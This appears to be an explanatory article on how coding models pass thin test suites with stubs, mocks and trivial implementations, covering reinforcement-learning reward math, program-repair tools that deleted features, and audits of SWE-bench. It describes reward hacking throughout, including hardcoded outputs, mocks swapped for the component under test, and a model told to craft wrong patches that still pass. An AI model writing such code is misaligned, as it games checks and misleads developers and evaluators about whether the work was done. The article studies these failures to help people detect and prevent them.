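# Stubs, mocks and trivial implementations that pass weak tests

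## What does a passing test show, and what are stubs and mocks?

Coding models are language models that write and repair software. Developers train these models, and benchmark makers rank them, largely by running automated tests on the code they produce. A test checks a program only on particular inputs, so a program can pass every test and still do little of what the task asks. It may contain a stub, which returns a placeholder instead of doing the real work. It may be a trivial implementation, which handles only what the tests check. Or a mock, which is a programmable stand-in, may replace the component that the tests are meant to check. Software engineers routinely use stubs and mocks for legitimate reasons, so finding one in a program doesn't by itself prove that anything is wrong.

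### Tests, reference solutions and coverage

A unit test runs one small piece of a program, usually a function or a class, on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. That piece is the component under test. Take a function that should return the distinct elements of a list in ascending order. A correct version in Python:

```python
def distinct_sorted(xs):
    out = []
    for x in sorted(xs):
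        if not out or x != out[-1]:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

The loop visits the elements in ascending order and adds an element only if the output is still empty or its last entry differs. Sorting puts equal elements side by side, so a comparison with the last entry is enough to drop every duplicate. Three tests come with the task:

| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| `[]` | `[]` |
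| `[3]` | `[3]` |
| `[1, 2]` | `[1, 2]` |

This stub passes all three:

```python
def distinct_sorted(xs):
    return xs
```

The stub returns its input list unchanged, without sorting it or removing duplicates. It passes the tests because every test input is already sorted and has no duplicates. It would return the wrong answer for `[2, 1]` or `[1, 1]`, but no test uses either input.

The correct version that comes with a task is called the reference solution, or gold patch. It shows that some program can pass the tests, and auditors can compare other programs with it.

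Dijkstra, in *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, argued that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that none remain. The reason was the number of possible inputs, far too large for anyone to demonstrate correctness by sampling. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, an audit of coding benchmarks, put a similar point in terms of sets. Let B(T) be the behaviour that the tests assert, B(P) the behaviour that the task description requires, and B(G) the behaviour of the reference solution. For a well-formed task,

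B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

In the example, B(T) contains three input-output pairs, while B(P) covers every list. B(G) also includes incidental choices, such as the reference always building a new list, which the task doesn't require. A pass guarantees agreement with the task only on B(T), so any defect in a passing program lies in B(P) but outside B(T). A thin test suite is one that leaves much of B(P) unchecked, and a wrong pass is a submission that passes without doing what the task requires.

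Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. *Branch coverage measurement*, a manual page for the Python tool Coverage.py, illustrates the difference between line and branch coverage with a function whose `if` condition is true in the only call. Every line runs, so line coverage is complete, but branch coverage is incomplete because the program never takes the path that skips the `if` body. The three tests above leave the same kind of gap, because they run every line of the reference solution but no input contains a duplicate, so the `if` condition is never false. Even full branch coverage would show only which code ran, not whether any test checked what it computed. Two stricter methods are mutation testing, which adds faults to a program to see whether any test fails, and property-based testing, which checks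 a general rule on many generated inputs.

It also matters which tests the model can see while it works. Held-out tests check the same task as the visible ones, but the model neither sees them nor earns reward on them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks built around this split. The model receives a written specification, starter code made of stubs, and a visible suite that tests features one at a time. The held-out suite tests those features in combination without adding requirements, and a reference implementation passes both suites. For a database, the visible tests cover selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a held-out query may combine all three. *SpecBench* subtracts the held-out pass rate from the visible one and uses the difference as a measure of how far the visible score overstates the work. If the only held-out test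 for the list function were `[2, 1, 2]` to `[1, 2]`, the stub would score 100% on the visible tests and zero on the held-out one.

### Passing as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Given a coding task, the model, which researchers call the policy, reads and edits files, runs commands and submits a change to the code, called a patch. The training system runs tests on the patch and converts the result into a number, the reward. It then adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

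The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a very short teaching version of the scoring step. The function saves the candidate code and the tests in a temporary folder and runs the tests with a three-second limit. It returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise, without examining how the code works.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the same all-or-nothing rule as the standard recipe for software engineering agents, which are models that work through a task by using tools. Write oₜ(s) = 1 if patch s passes test t, and 0 if it fails. With m tests the reward is

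R(s) = o₁(s) × o₂(s) × … × oₘ(s),

so one failure brings the whole product to zero. These tests are usually hidden from the model but not held out, since the model earns its reward on them.

Training systems commonly sample several attempts at one task and compare them. An attempt's advantage sets how strongly training encourages or discourages the choices in it. In the default method of Xu and colleagues, the advantage starts from the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the other attempts. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the list function, with the three tests above as the reward. One attempt is the reference solution, one is the stub `return xs`, and two crash. Each crashing attempt gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. The reference solution and the stub each get 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, so training encourages them equally.

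If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Some developers therefore reward the fraction of tests passed, so that partial work gets some credit. The stub still gets full reward because it passes all three tests.

For larger tasks, the tests usually come from the history of real software projects. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) start from a pull request, a proposed change that a project has accepted, and split it into a fix patch and a test patch. They restore the project to its state before the fix and build a script that runs the tests. The script qualifies only if it fails on the old code with the new tests added and passes once the fix is also applied. This rules out tests that the old code already passes, but thin tests can still qualify because the check compares only two programs, the unfixed one and the reference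 solution. The three list tests would qualify because they fail while the function is missing and pass once the reference is in place. The Qwen Team acknowledge that the check does not guarantee that the tests match the task description.

Fail-to-pass tests fail before a fix and should pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests already pass before the fix and check that it doesn't break existing behaviour. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another large model, describes a pipeline that automatically extracts both kinds from real issues. Xu and colleagues found that pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests in most of the tasks they trained on. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a patch that changes nothing can therefore earn most of the reward.

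Developers now use such rewards at scale. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes using a pass/fail script as the direct reward in training, and its developers applied the method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, their flagship model at the time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 64 attempts per task, each with up to 200 rounds of interaction. It computes rewards from compilation and test results, without human annotation. At that volume, no person reads the patches during training.

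Weak tests were a documented problem by at least June 2024. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) noted that some coding tasks have few tests and incomplete coverage, which makes the raw pass/fail signal noisy. Its developers trained a separate model to predict quality from that signal, and got better results using the model's scores as the reward. Six months later, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based checks, including test cases, as resistant to manipulation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used predefined test cases for competition programming and avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they were prone to reward hacking, which means scoring high on the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. These positions are compatible because a model cannot sway a test runner with persuasive text, as it might sway a learned judge, but it can easily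 pass tests that check little.

### Stubs, mocks and fakes in ordinary software work

Most components depend on others, such as a clock, a database or a mail server, and some of those are slow, unavailable or risky to run during a test. *Test Double Patterns* (Meszaros, 2007), a chapter of a standard book on automated testing, uses "test double", by analogy with a film's stunt double, for anything that replaces such a dependency while a test runs. Meszaros stresses that the double replaces the dependency, not the component being tested, which the chapter calls the "system under test" (SUT).

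In this vocabulary, a stub feeds chosen values to the component being tested. One of Meszaros's examples is a function that displays the current time. A test that expects "Midnight" will almost never pass with the real clock, but it will pass at any hour with a stub clock that always returns midnight. Testers also use stubs to inject errors and see how the component behaves when a dependency fails.

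Strictly speaking, a mock comes with expectations about how the component will call it. *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (Fowler, 2007) gives the example of a shop that should send an email when it cannot fill an order. The test replaces the real mail service so that customers don't receive test emails. A stub stores the messages, and the test counts them after the order fails. With a mock, the tester specifies in advance that the order must call `send` once, and the test fails if it does not.

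A fake is a working but lighter substitute. Meszaros's team replaced a database with tables held in memory, and their tests ran 50 times faster.

Everyday usage is looser, and Meszaros observes that people often say "mock object" when they mean a stub, and sometimes even a fake. In work on coding models, a mock is generally any programmable stand-in that returns the answers someone set for it, while a stub is code that returns a fixed, default or placeholder value where a real implementation should be. This kind of stub matches what Meszaros calls a temporary test stub, an empty shell with hard-coded return statements that the real component later replaces. Fowler describes the same habit in test-driven development, where programmers write the tests first. They hard-code the response that the test needs, see the test pass, and then replace the hard-coded response with proper code. If they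 skip that last step, the test still passes even though they haven't written a real implementation.

People and coding agents both use mocks often. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) covers more than 1.2 million commits, or recorded code changes, from 2025. Coding agents added mocks in 36% of their commits, compared with 26% for everyone else. These must be shares of commits that touch tests, since agents changed test files in only 23% of all their commits. The figures do not separate useful mocks from harmful ones. Meszaros advises keeping at least one test that runs without any test double, and warns that people new to stubs often replace part of the component they are trying to test.

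### Three ways to pass without doing the work

The simplest trivial implementation returns a placeholder or a default, as `return xs` does. Yao and colleagues found a subtler case in Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task was to move readers' notes from one work to another without losing any note that conflicted with an existing one, and to report how many moves had failed. A GPT-5.6 model wrote code that always returned 1 as the number of failures. The test for this behaviour set up exactly one conflict, so 1 was correct. With two conflicts, the count is wrong and notes that could have moved stay where they were. The task description did refer to recording "one failure", and Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent.

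A model can also write working code for the tested paths and nothing else. If the list task had a fourth test that expected `[2, 1]` to become `[1, 2]`, the stub would fail, but `return sorted(xs)` would pass all four tests without removing duplicates. In a task from Navidrome, a music server, the model had to find the image files for each album, store their locations in a new database column and trigger a rescan of the library. The one graded test checked that a folder scan picked up the name `cover.jpg`. The audited patch scanned the folders but never created the column. Yao and colleagues report that the project's existing storage tests fail on this patch, but the benchmark did not run them.

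The remaining route is to put a mock where the component under test should be:

```python
with patch("lists.distinct_sorted", return_value=[1, 2]):
    assert lists.distinct_sorted([2, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]
```

Here `patch` swaps the function for a mock that always returns `[1, 2]`, and the test compares that value with itself, so it passes no matter what the real function contains. A model can do this in tests it writes itself or put the stand-in inside code that someone else's tests import.

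*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes similar behavior in agents that had to install what a project needed and get its tests running. Matter built projects that required a package the agents could not legitimately obtain, for instance because it was on a private server and they had no password. The tests could pass only if an agent invented a replacement or altered the tests. In one series with no rule against inventing packages, the tests passed in all 16 runs. Unit tests ordinarily replace dependencies, but here the task was to obtain the real package.

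*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes an agent that opens the file of test cases and writes code that returns the listed output for each input. This differs from writing a stub or a trivial implementation, which needs no such list. All of this code can pass a suite that nobody has altered, whereas editing the tests changes the check itself.

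## Why does a thin test suite reward code that does almost nothing?

A thin test suite can reach full coverage, the usual measure of thoroughness, and still accept a stub. In training on a hard task, that stub can earn reward more reliably than a genuine attempt. Researchers documented a similar effect in automatic program repair in 2015, when they found that tools searching for patches that passed the tests had mostly produced patches that deleted features.

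### Full coverage and a missing sort

The stub `return xs` has 100% coverage because any test that calls the function runs its only line. Coverage tools measure only the code the model submits, so they cannot flag a sort or a duplicate check that the model never wrote.

Coverage of the reference solution is more informative. The solution has four branches, since the program can go from the `for` line into the loop body or on to `return`, and from the `if` line to `append` or back to the loop. The empty list leads straight to `return`, while `[3]` and `[1, 2]` lead through the loop and `append`. The three tests therefore take three of the four branches and miss only the one that skips a duplicate.

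A developer who noticed the gap would add a test that expects `[1, 1]` to become `[1]`. Branch coverage rises to 100%, and the stub now fails because it returns `[1, 1]`. But this version passes all four tests:

```python
def distinct_sorted(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if not out or x != out[-1]:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

The function never sorts its input, so it would return `[2, 1]` unchanged. The tests don't expose this because every test input is already in order. The reference solution sorts by calling `sorted(xs)`, which adds no branch to the solution's own code, and that line counts as covered whether or not the input needed sorting. Some stricter measures that look at each part of a compound condition would not detect the problem either, because the four tests produce all three possible cases of the `if` condition: the output is empty, the new element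 differs from the last one, or the two are equal.

Researchers have long disagreed about how well coverage predicts a suite's ability to catch faults in real software. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs. They made 31,000 suites by randomly selecting from the developers' tests, then ran them on mutants, copies of a program with one deliberate fault each. They measured a suite's effectiveness as the share of mutants that made at least one of its tests fail.

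Larger suites had higher coverage and caught more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of equal size. In that comparison, the rank correlation between coverage and effectiveness for Joda Time, a date library, fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, the correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants caught fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Correlations were generally weaker when Inozemtseva and Holmes counted only mutants in code that the suite ran. This measure is the closest to the problem with stubs because it shows how well tests check the code they execute. Stricter kinds of coverage added little. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can point to untested code, but that a suite with high coverage is not necessarily effective.

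The researchers assumed that any mutant the full test suite missed behaved like the original program, so they excluded it. This removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI, and the comparison therefore left out faults that none of the developers' tests could catch.

At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared complete test suites from many open-source projects and found that statement coverage, which is close to line coverage, was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite caught.

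Gopinath and Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which tried to resolve the contradiction. They objected to comparing random suites of a fixed size because developers don't choose tests at random, and because coverage rises with the number of tests, so holding that number fixed necessarily weakens the correlation.

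Chen and colleagues then built suites for 231 real bugs, adding one test at a time. One procedure added a test only if it increased coverage, another only if it caught a new mutant, and a third chose at random. At equal size, suites built for coverage caught more bugs than random ones. They also caught at least as many bugs as suites built to catch mutants, until no remaining test could increase coverage. The mutant procedure could keep adding tests after that, and its finished suites caught more bugs than the finished coverage suites.

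Coverage is therefore a reasonable guide to which test to add next, but weak evidence that a finished suite would reject a stub. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) also found a weak link in tests written by language models, with correlations below 0.5 between coverage and the detection of real bugs. Coverage was more useful for comparing one model with another than for comparing suites from the same model, where the correlations were typically below 0.2.

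The faults in these studies were mutants or ordinary bugs, and nobody was searching for faulty code that would pass. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, searches for code that passes the tests and makes it more common, whether or not it is correct.

### When a stub earns more than an honest attempt

Consider a model that can do one of two things with a task. With probability p it submits a stub, and otherwise it makes an honest attempt. The stub passes the tests with probability s and the honest attempt with probability q. The average reward is

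R = ps + (1 − p)q.

A model does not store p directly. It computes p from a number z, called a logit, which can take any value: p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A small increase in z changes p at the rate p(1 − p), so the gradient of the average reward is

dR/dz = p(1 − p)(s − q).

Training adjusts the model to increase its reward, so the model writes stubs more often whenever a stub is more likely to pass the tests than a real attempt, regardless of which code does the job better. Thin tests make stubs more likely to pass, and hard tasks make real attempts more likely to fail.

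| Situation | p | s | q | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tests, hard task | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.063 |
| Thin tests, easy task | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.009 |
| Thorough tests, hard task | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.027 |
| Thin tests, hard task, rare stub | 0.001 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.0007 |

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an expression of the same form for training that compares several attempts at one task, with average advantages in place of s and q. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of this kind, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

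Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard task and only a stub passes. The average reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The advantages are

stub: (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65

each honest attempt: (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38.

Training strongly encourages the stub and discourages the seven honest attempts equally, even if one was a single line away from working. If two honest attempts had also passed, each of the three would have received about +1.29. The rarer a pass is within the group, the more weight it gets. This helps a model learn from an occasional real success on a difficult problem, but it gives an equally rare stub the same weight.

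If the model comes to submit the stub every time, all eight attempts pass and it stops learning from the task, just as it would if all eight failed, even though it has never solved the task. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including wrong answers. They also found that unit tests err mainly by accepting wrong programs, while rule-based checks of mathematical answers err mainly by rejecting correct ones.

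### The stub has to appear first

If p is zero, the gradient is zero too, even if a stub would easily pass the tests, because training can only reinforce code that the model has sampled. Rad and colleagues call this a support barrier, meaning that a kind of solution with no initial probability cannot emerge from this training. The barrier also applies to correct solutions. If the model can't solve a task and its only passing attempts are stubs, training can reinforce only the stubs.

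Training may reinforce stubs even if the model rarely writes them at first. If the model writes a stub in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains at least one stub with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. With 64 attempts per task, the number used for Nemotron-Cascade 2, the probability is about 47%. Training also includes many similar tasks, which give stubs more chances to appear.

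*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives evidence that models often write such code from the start. In its experiment on naturally weak tests, three unrelated models produced the same characteristic wrong programs before any training. Those programs passed the weak tests and so earned reward.

A shortcut that appears in the samples may not spread. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on long sums of decimal numbers and deliberately introduced errors into the automatic check. In one series, the check accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, even if the sum was wrong.

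The model learned to open with "Certainly" when the check rewarded that word, but it usually still worked through the sum. When the check rewarded "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a correct check, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Performance collapsed when a phrase was common at the start and usually accompanied wrong answers. When a phrase was rare at the start and accompanied wrong answers, the model used it less and less, and it did no harm. This is probably because the gradient towards the shortcut is small when p is small, so q can rise in the meantime. With a correct check, these models improved from about 20% to 90% accuracy, which would leave little gap between s and q.

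A stub resembles the "python" case more than the "Certainly" case, because it replaces the work instead of accompanying it. Whether it spreads should therefore depend heavily on how often the model writes stubs before training. But Egashira and colleagues worked only with arithmetic and artificial errors, and they list code generation among the areas that still need testing.

### A mixture of thin and thorough tests

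Training sets contain many tasks, and only some have thin tests. Suppose that a stub always passes on 20% of the tasks and never on the rest, while an honest attempt passes 30% of the time on every task and is correct whenever it passes. The average results are:

| What the model does | Share of tasks passed | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes an honest attempt | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always submits a stub | 0.20 | 0 |
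| Submits a stub on thin tasks only | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The measured score in the last row is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. A model that can tell the two kinds of task apart raises its measured score by almost half while solving a fifth fewer tasks.

A model that cannot tell the tasks apart has to use one approach for all of them. Its stubs pass 20% of the time on average, compared with 30% for honest attempts, so training makes stubs rarer. Training would favor stubs on all tasks only if honest attempts passed less than 20% of the time.

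These figures depend on several simplifications. A thin suite would also accept some honest but defective attempts, so q should be higher on thin tasks. If q were 0.8 on those tasks, a model that always tried honestly would score 0.40, and the gain from using stubs would shrink to 0.04.

The calculation also holds q fixed, although training normally raises it by improving honest attempts. The stub's advantage disappears as q approaches 1, but on a thin task the gradient never pushes the model away from a stub that always passes, because honest attempts can at best earn the same reward.

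The model must also be able to recognise a thin task, which is easy if it can read the tests. If the tests are hidden, it would have to learn from repeated rewards that very little code is enough to pass certain kinds of task. As for the assumed 20%, Gupta and Joshi cite an attacker that found a passing but known-wrong patch for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes. Such patches need not be stubs, so this doesn't establish the share of tasks that a stub would pass.

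The ability to tell tasks apart also matters for a more optimistic prediction. Rad and colleagues predict the direction of training from the pass rate of correct programs minus that of wrong ones. If the difference is positive, they predict that training will eliminate wrong programs and that errors in the tests will only slow this down.

In the example, suppose the tests accept every correct program and the only wrong programs are stubs. Across all tasks, the pass rate of correct programs minus that of stubs is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so stubs should disappear. Within the thin tasks, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so the rewards give the model no reason to prefer a correct program to a stub. The average across all tasks is a good guide to whether stubs will disappear only if the model treats all tasks alike.

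*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* offers some support for both views. It places ordinary weak suites in the range where wrong programs should not multiply, and Gupta and Joshi report that training on its weak tests did not affect held-out accuracy. But repairing the suites of just 18 of the 250 training tasks would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that an error's frequency matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger it. A model can learn to trigger this kind of error by submitting a stub on a thinly tested task, because the same code passes every time.

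In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of correct solution earn equal reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. The update depends only on reward, so a stub that always passes should be treated the same as a correct program. If the model initially writes the stub more often, the stub should eventually replace the correct program. This prediction comes from a simplified model, and Rad and colleagues' experiments flipped rewards at random instead of using thin tests.

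### How program repair tools learned to delete features

Automatic program repair shows what happens when a search for passing code uses thin tests. A repair tool takes a program that fails at least one test, generates many possible patches, and keeps any that pass the whole suite. GenProg, a prominent repair tool, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the patches that pass the most tests. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in real C programs.

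In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They first reran the test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one test input.

Many of these patches passed because the test scripts checked too little. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error. For PHP, a programming language, the patched version also ran the test script, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

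Qi and colleagues then examined the 110 GenProg patches that did produce the right output on every test input. Only five were correct, and they covered two defects. The other tools had similar results:

| Tool | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a patch that passes | Defects with a correct patch | Passing patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
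| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

The last column counts patches that had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting a single `return` or `exit`. Some looked complicated, but they worked by removing functionality.

Qi and colleagues often found that one test exposed a bug in a feature no other test used, so removing the feature also removed the failure. One set of patches left the compression tool gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, the defect was a faulty check for integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. One test set off the check when it shouldn't have, and no test required the check to work properly, so the patches deleted it. This reopened a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code.

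Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, to find out how much the more elaborate searches added. Kali can delete a line or block, force an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or insert an early `return`. In a function that returns an integer, the inserted statement returns 0 or −1, which can turn the function into a stub. On the same 105 defects, Kali found passing patches for 27 and correct ones for three, while GenProg had found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for two.

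Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg with repaired scripts and new tests that exposed its incorrect patches. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, GenProg produced no patches.

One suggested explanation is that GenProg could produce only certain kinds of edit, which may not have included the right fix for most defects. A later repair tool could in principle generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have produced only three of those patches.

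The other possibility is that the search had too little to guide it. GenProg scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. In most cases the unpatched program already passed all but one, so the score could not show whether a candidate was getting closer to a real fix.

In the earlier calculation, q was close to zero for GenProg, while s was often high. Current coding models have a much higher q on comparable repairs, which makes stubs less attractive. But reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so a habit that earns reward on one task can carry over to others. GenProg began a new search for each defect, so deleting a feature in gzip did not make it more likely to delete one in PHP.

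## How often do real test suites accept code that does not do the job?

Published estimates range from under 1% to more than half, largely because researchers count different things. Some have a model search for wrong code that passes the tests, and report the share of tasks where it finds any. Others report how many of the passing submissions from models' ordinary attempts are wrong, as a share of all passing submissions. Most compare the code with a reference solution and must then decide whether a difference in behaviour is an error or a valid alternative.

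### Eighty times as many tests

In 2023, developers commonly ranked coding models by their scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests automatically. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each task, and EvalPlus produced many more by altering them, for example by repeating a list item or adding 1 to a number. This raised the average to 764 tests per task. EvalPlus then ran each model's code and the reference solution on the same inputs and compared the outputs.

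GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% with the extra tests, so about one in seven of its programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Two open models beat ChatGPT on the expanded tests but not on the original ones.

One of the wrong programs was supposed to return the distinct elements that two lists share, in ascending order, a task much like the list function in the earlier examples. ChatGPT's code sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. Python sets of small numbers often come out in ascending order anyway, and the original tests missed the mistake. An added test that used `[6, 8, 1]` for both lists caught it.

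Liu and colleagues also looked for a smaller set of tests that would work as well. When they kept just enough tests to preserve branch coverage, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%, so most of its wrong programs passed again. Keeping enough tests to catch the same mutants lowered the score to 82.9%. Keeping tests that other models' wrong programs had failed worked best, lowering the score to 78.7% with about 14 tests per task.

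Comparing code with a reference solution works only if the reference is right. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's reference solutions. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected the 31st of every month because of a missing pair of brackets. None of the original tests revealed the error.

### Different from the reference, but is it wrong?

For larger programs, a difference from the reference is harder to interpret. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real Python projects, each based on an issue (a bug report or feature request). It grades a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran the projects' other tests on passing patches from three coding agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

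Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests that would pass with the agent's patch and fail with the reference, or the reverse. On these tests, 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference. They examined 77 of those patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the intended behaviour. Leaving out the undecided patches, they estimated from the 22 clear errors that at least 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

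One clearly wrong patch resembles those that GenProg produced by deleting checks. SymPy, a mathematics library, rejects points with imaginary coordinates. In one mode it also rejected ordinary points, a bug the agent was supposed to fix. The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, so SymPy accepted both kinds of point.

One undecided case involved Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when users tried to save certain figures for later use. The agent's patch prevented the crash by discarding the figure's canvas, the object that displays it, while the reference patch kept the canvas available after reloading. The person who reported the issue asked only for the crash to stop, so either behaviour might have satisfied them.

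### Attacking the tests on purpose

These patches came from agents that were trying to solve the issue. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) instead told a model to find wrong patches that would pass. Rajan gave the model the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and it proposed up to three patches per task. Rajan then used the task's container, an isolated environment with the project and its dependencies, to run the patches that the model rated as likely to succeed.

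A passing patch might still be a correct fix, so Rajan compared it with the reference in two steps. A script first checked whether the changed lines matched, ignoring spacing and comments. If they differed, another model wrote a probe, a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and labels each input by whether the issue describes it. Rajan ran the probe twice on the reference, to discard inputs whose results varied by chance, and once on the patch. Rajan counted the task as hackable if any passing patch gave a different result from the reference on any remaining input.

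Rajan tried this on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two Claude models as attackers:

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks with a difference on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs. The tests were the same throughout, so these rates depend on both the tests and the attacker. The last row is closer to the situation of a model in training, which does not see the reference. Such a model often cannot see the tests either, but it gets many more attempts.

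Several of the patches were stubs or close to it. In a Django task about converting binary data held in `memoryview` objects, one patch returned the fixed value `b'memoryview'` for every such object. Another Django patch passed on security settings for a database connection only if the certificate file had the name used in the test. A patch for Astropy, an astronomy library, was supposed to make a class copy documentation to its properties, but it did so only for a property called `bar`, and always with the text "BAR".

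The first version of the audit, in June 2026, did not compare patches with the reference fix and reported that 28.6% of the tasks were hackable. On three of those 14 tasks, the attacker had passed only by writing the reference fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched it.

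The higher rates also include some valid alternatives, because any difference from the reference counts. A person read and labeled the 20 Sonnet 4 patches that had passed the text comparison, and the labels agreed with the probes about which patches behaved like the reference. The rate in the first row falls from 22.4% to 16.3% if only the patches this reader considered hacks are counted. Nobody read the Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed. All 49 tasks come from Astropy and Django, so the sample is narrow.

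Rajan also checked whether other models pass hackable tasks unusually often. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate on the 28 tasks that the attacker, Sonnet 5.5, hacked in its first run was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all 32 tasks that the attacker passed, whether by hacking or with a correct fix. Hacking a task requires passing it, so hackable tasks tend to be ones that are easy for models to pass anyway. When Rajan combined three attacker runs, a modest association remained that this tendency did not explain.

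### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan examined data used to train a coding agent to find out what code the tests had already accepted, since an attack shows only what they would accept. SWE-smith, a project that makes training tasks by inserting bugs into working software, released 5,016 attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers had kept these attempts because their patches passed the tests. The model learned by imitating them, not through reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which code it learned from.

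Rajan excluded patches identical to the reference, then used probes to compare one patch per task with the reference. Of the 873 patches with a clear result, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 19.4% (169) did so on an input that the issue described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 patches and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless differences included the order or formatting of the output. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

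The wrong fixes make up 6.9% of the 873 patches. A second model, which did not see the first verdicts, also marked 56 of them as wrong, along with 32 other patches. The rate is 6.4% counting only patches that both models marked as wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did. No person labelled any of these cases.

Two other data sets gave somewhat lower rates:

| Training data | Patches compared | Different on an input the issue describes | Judged wrong |
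|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | not reported | 9 (2.3%) |

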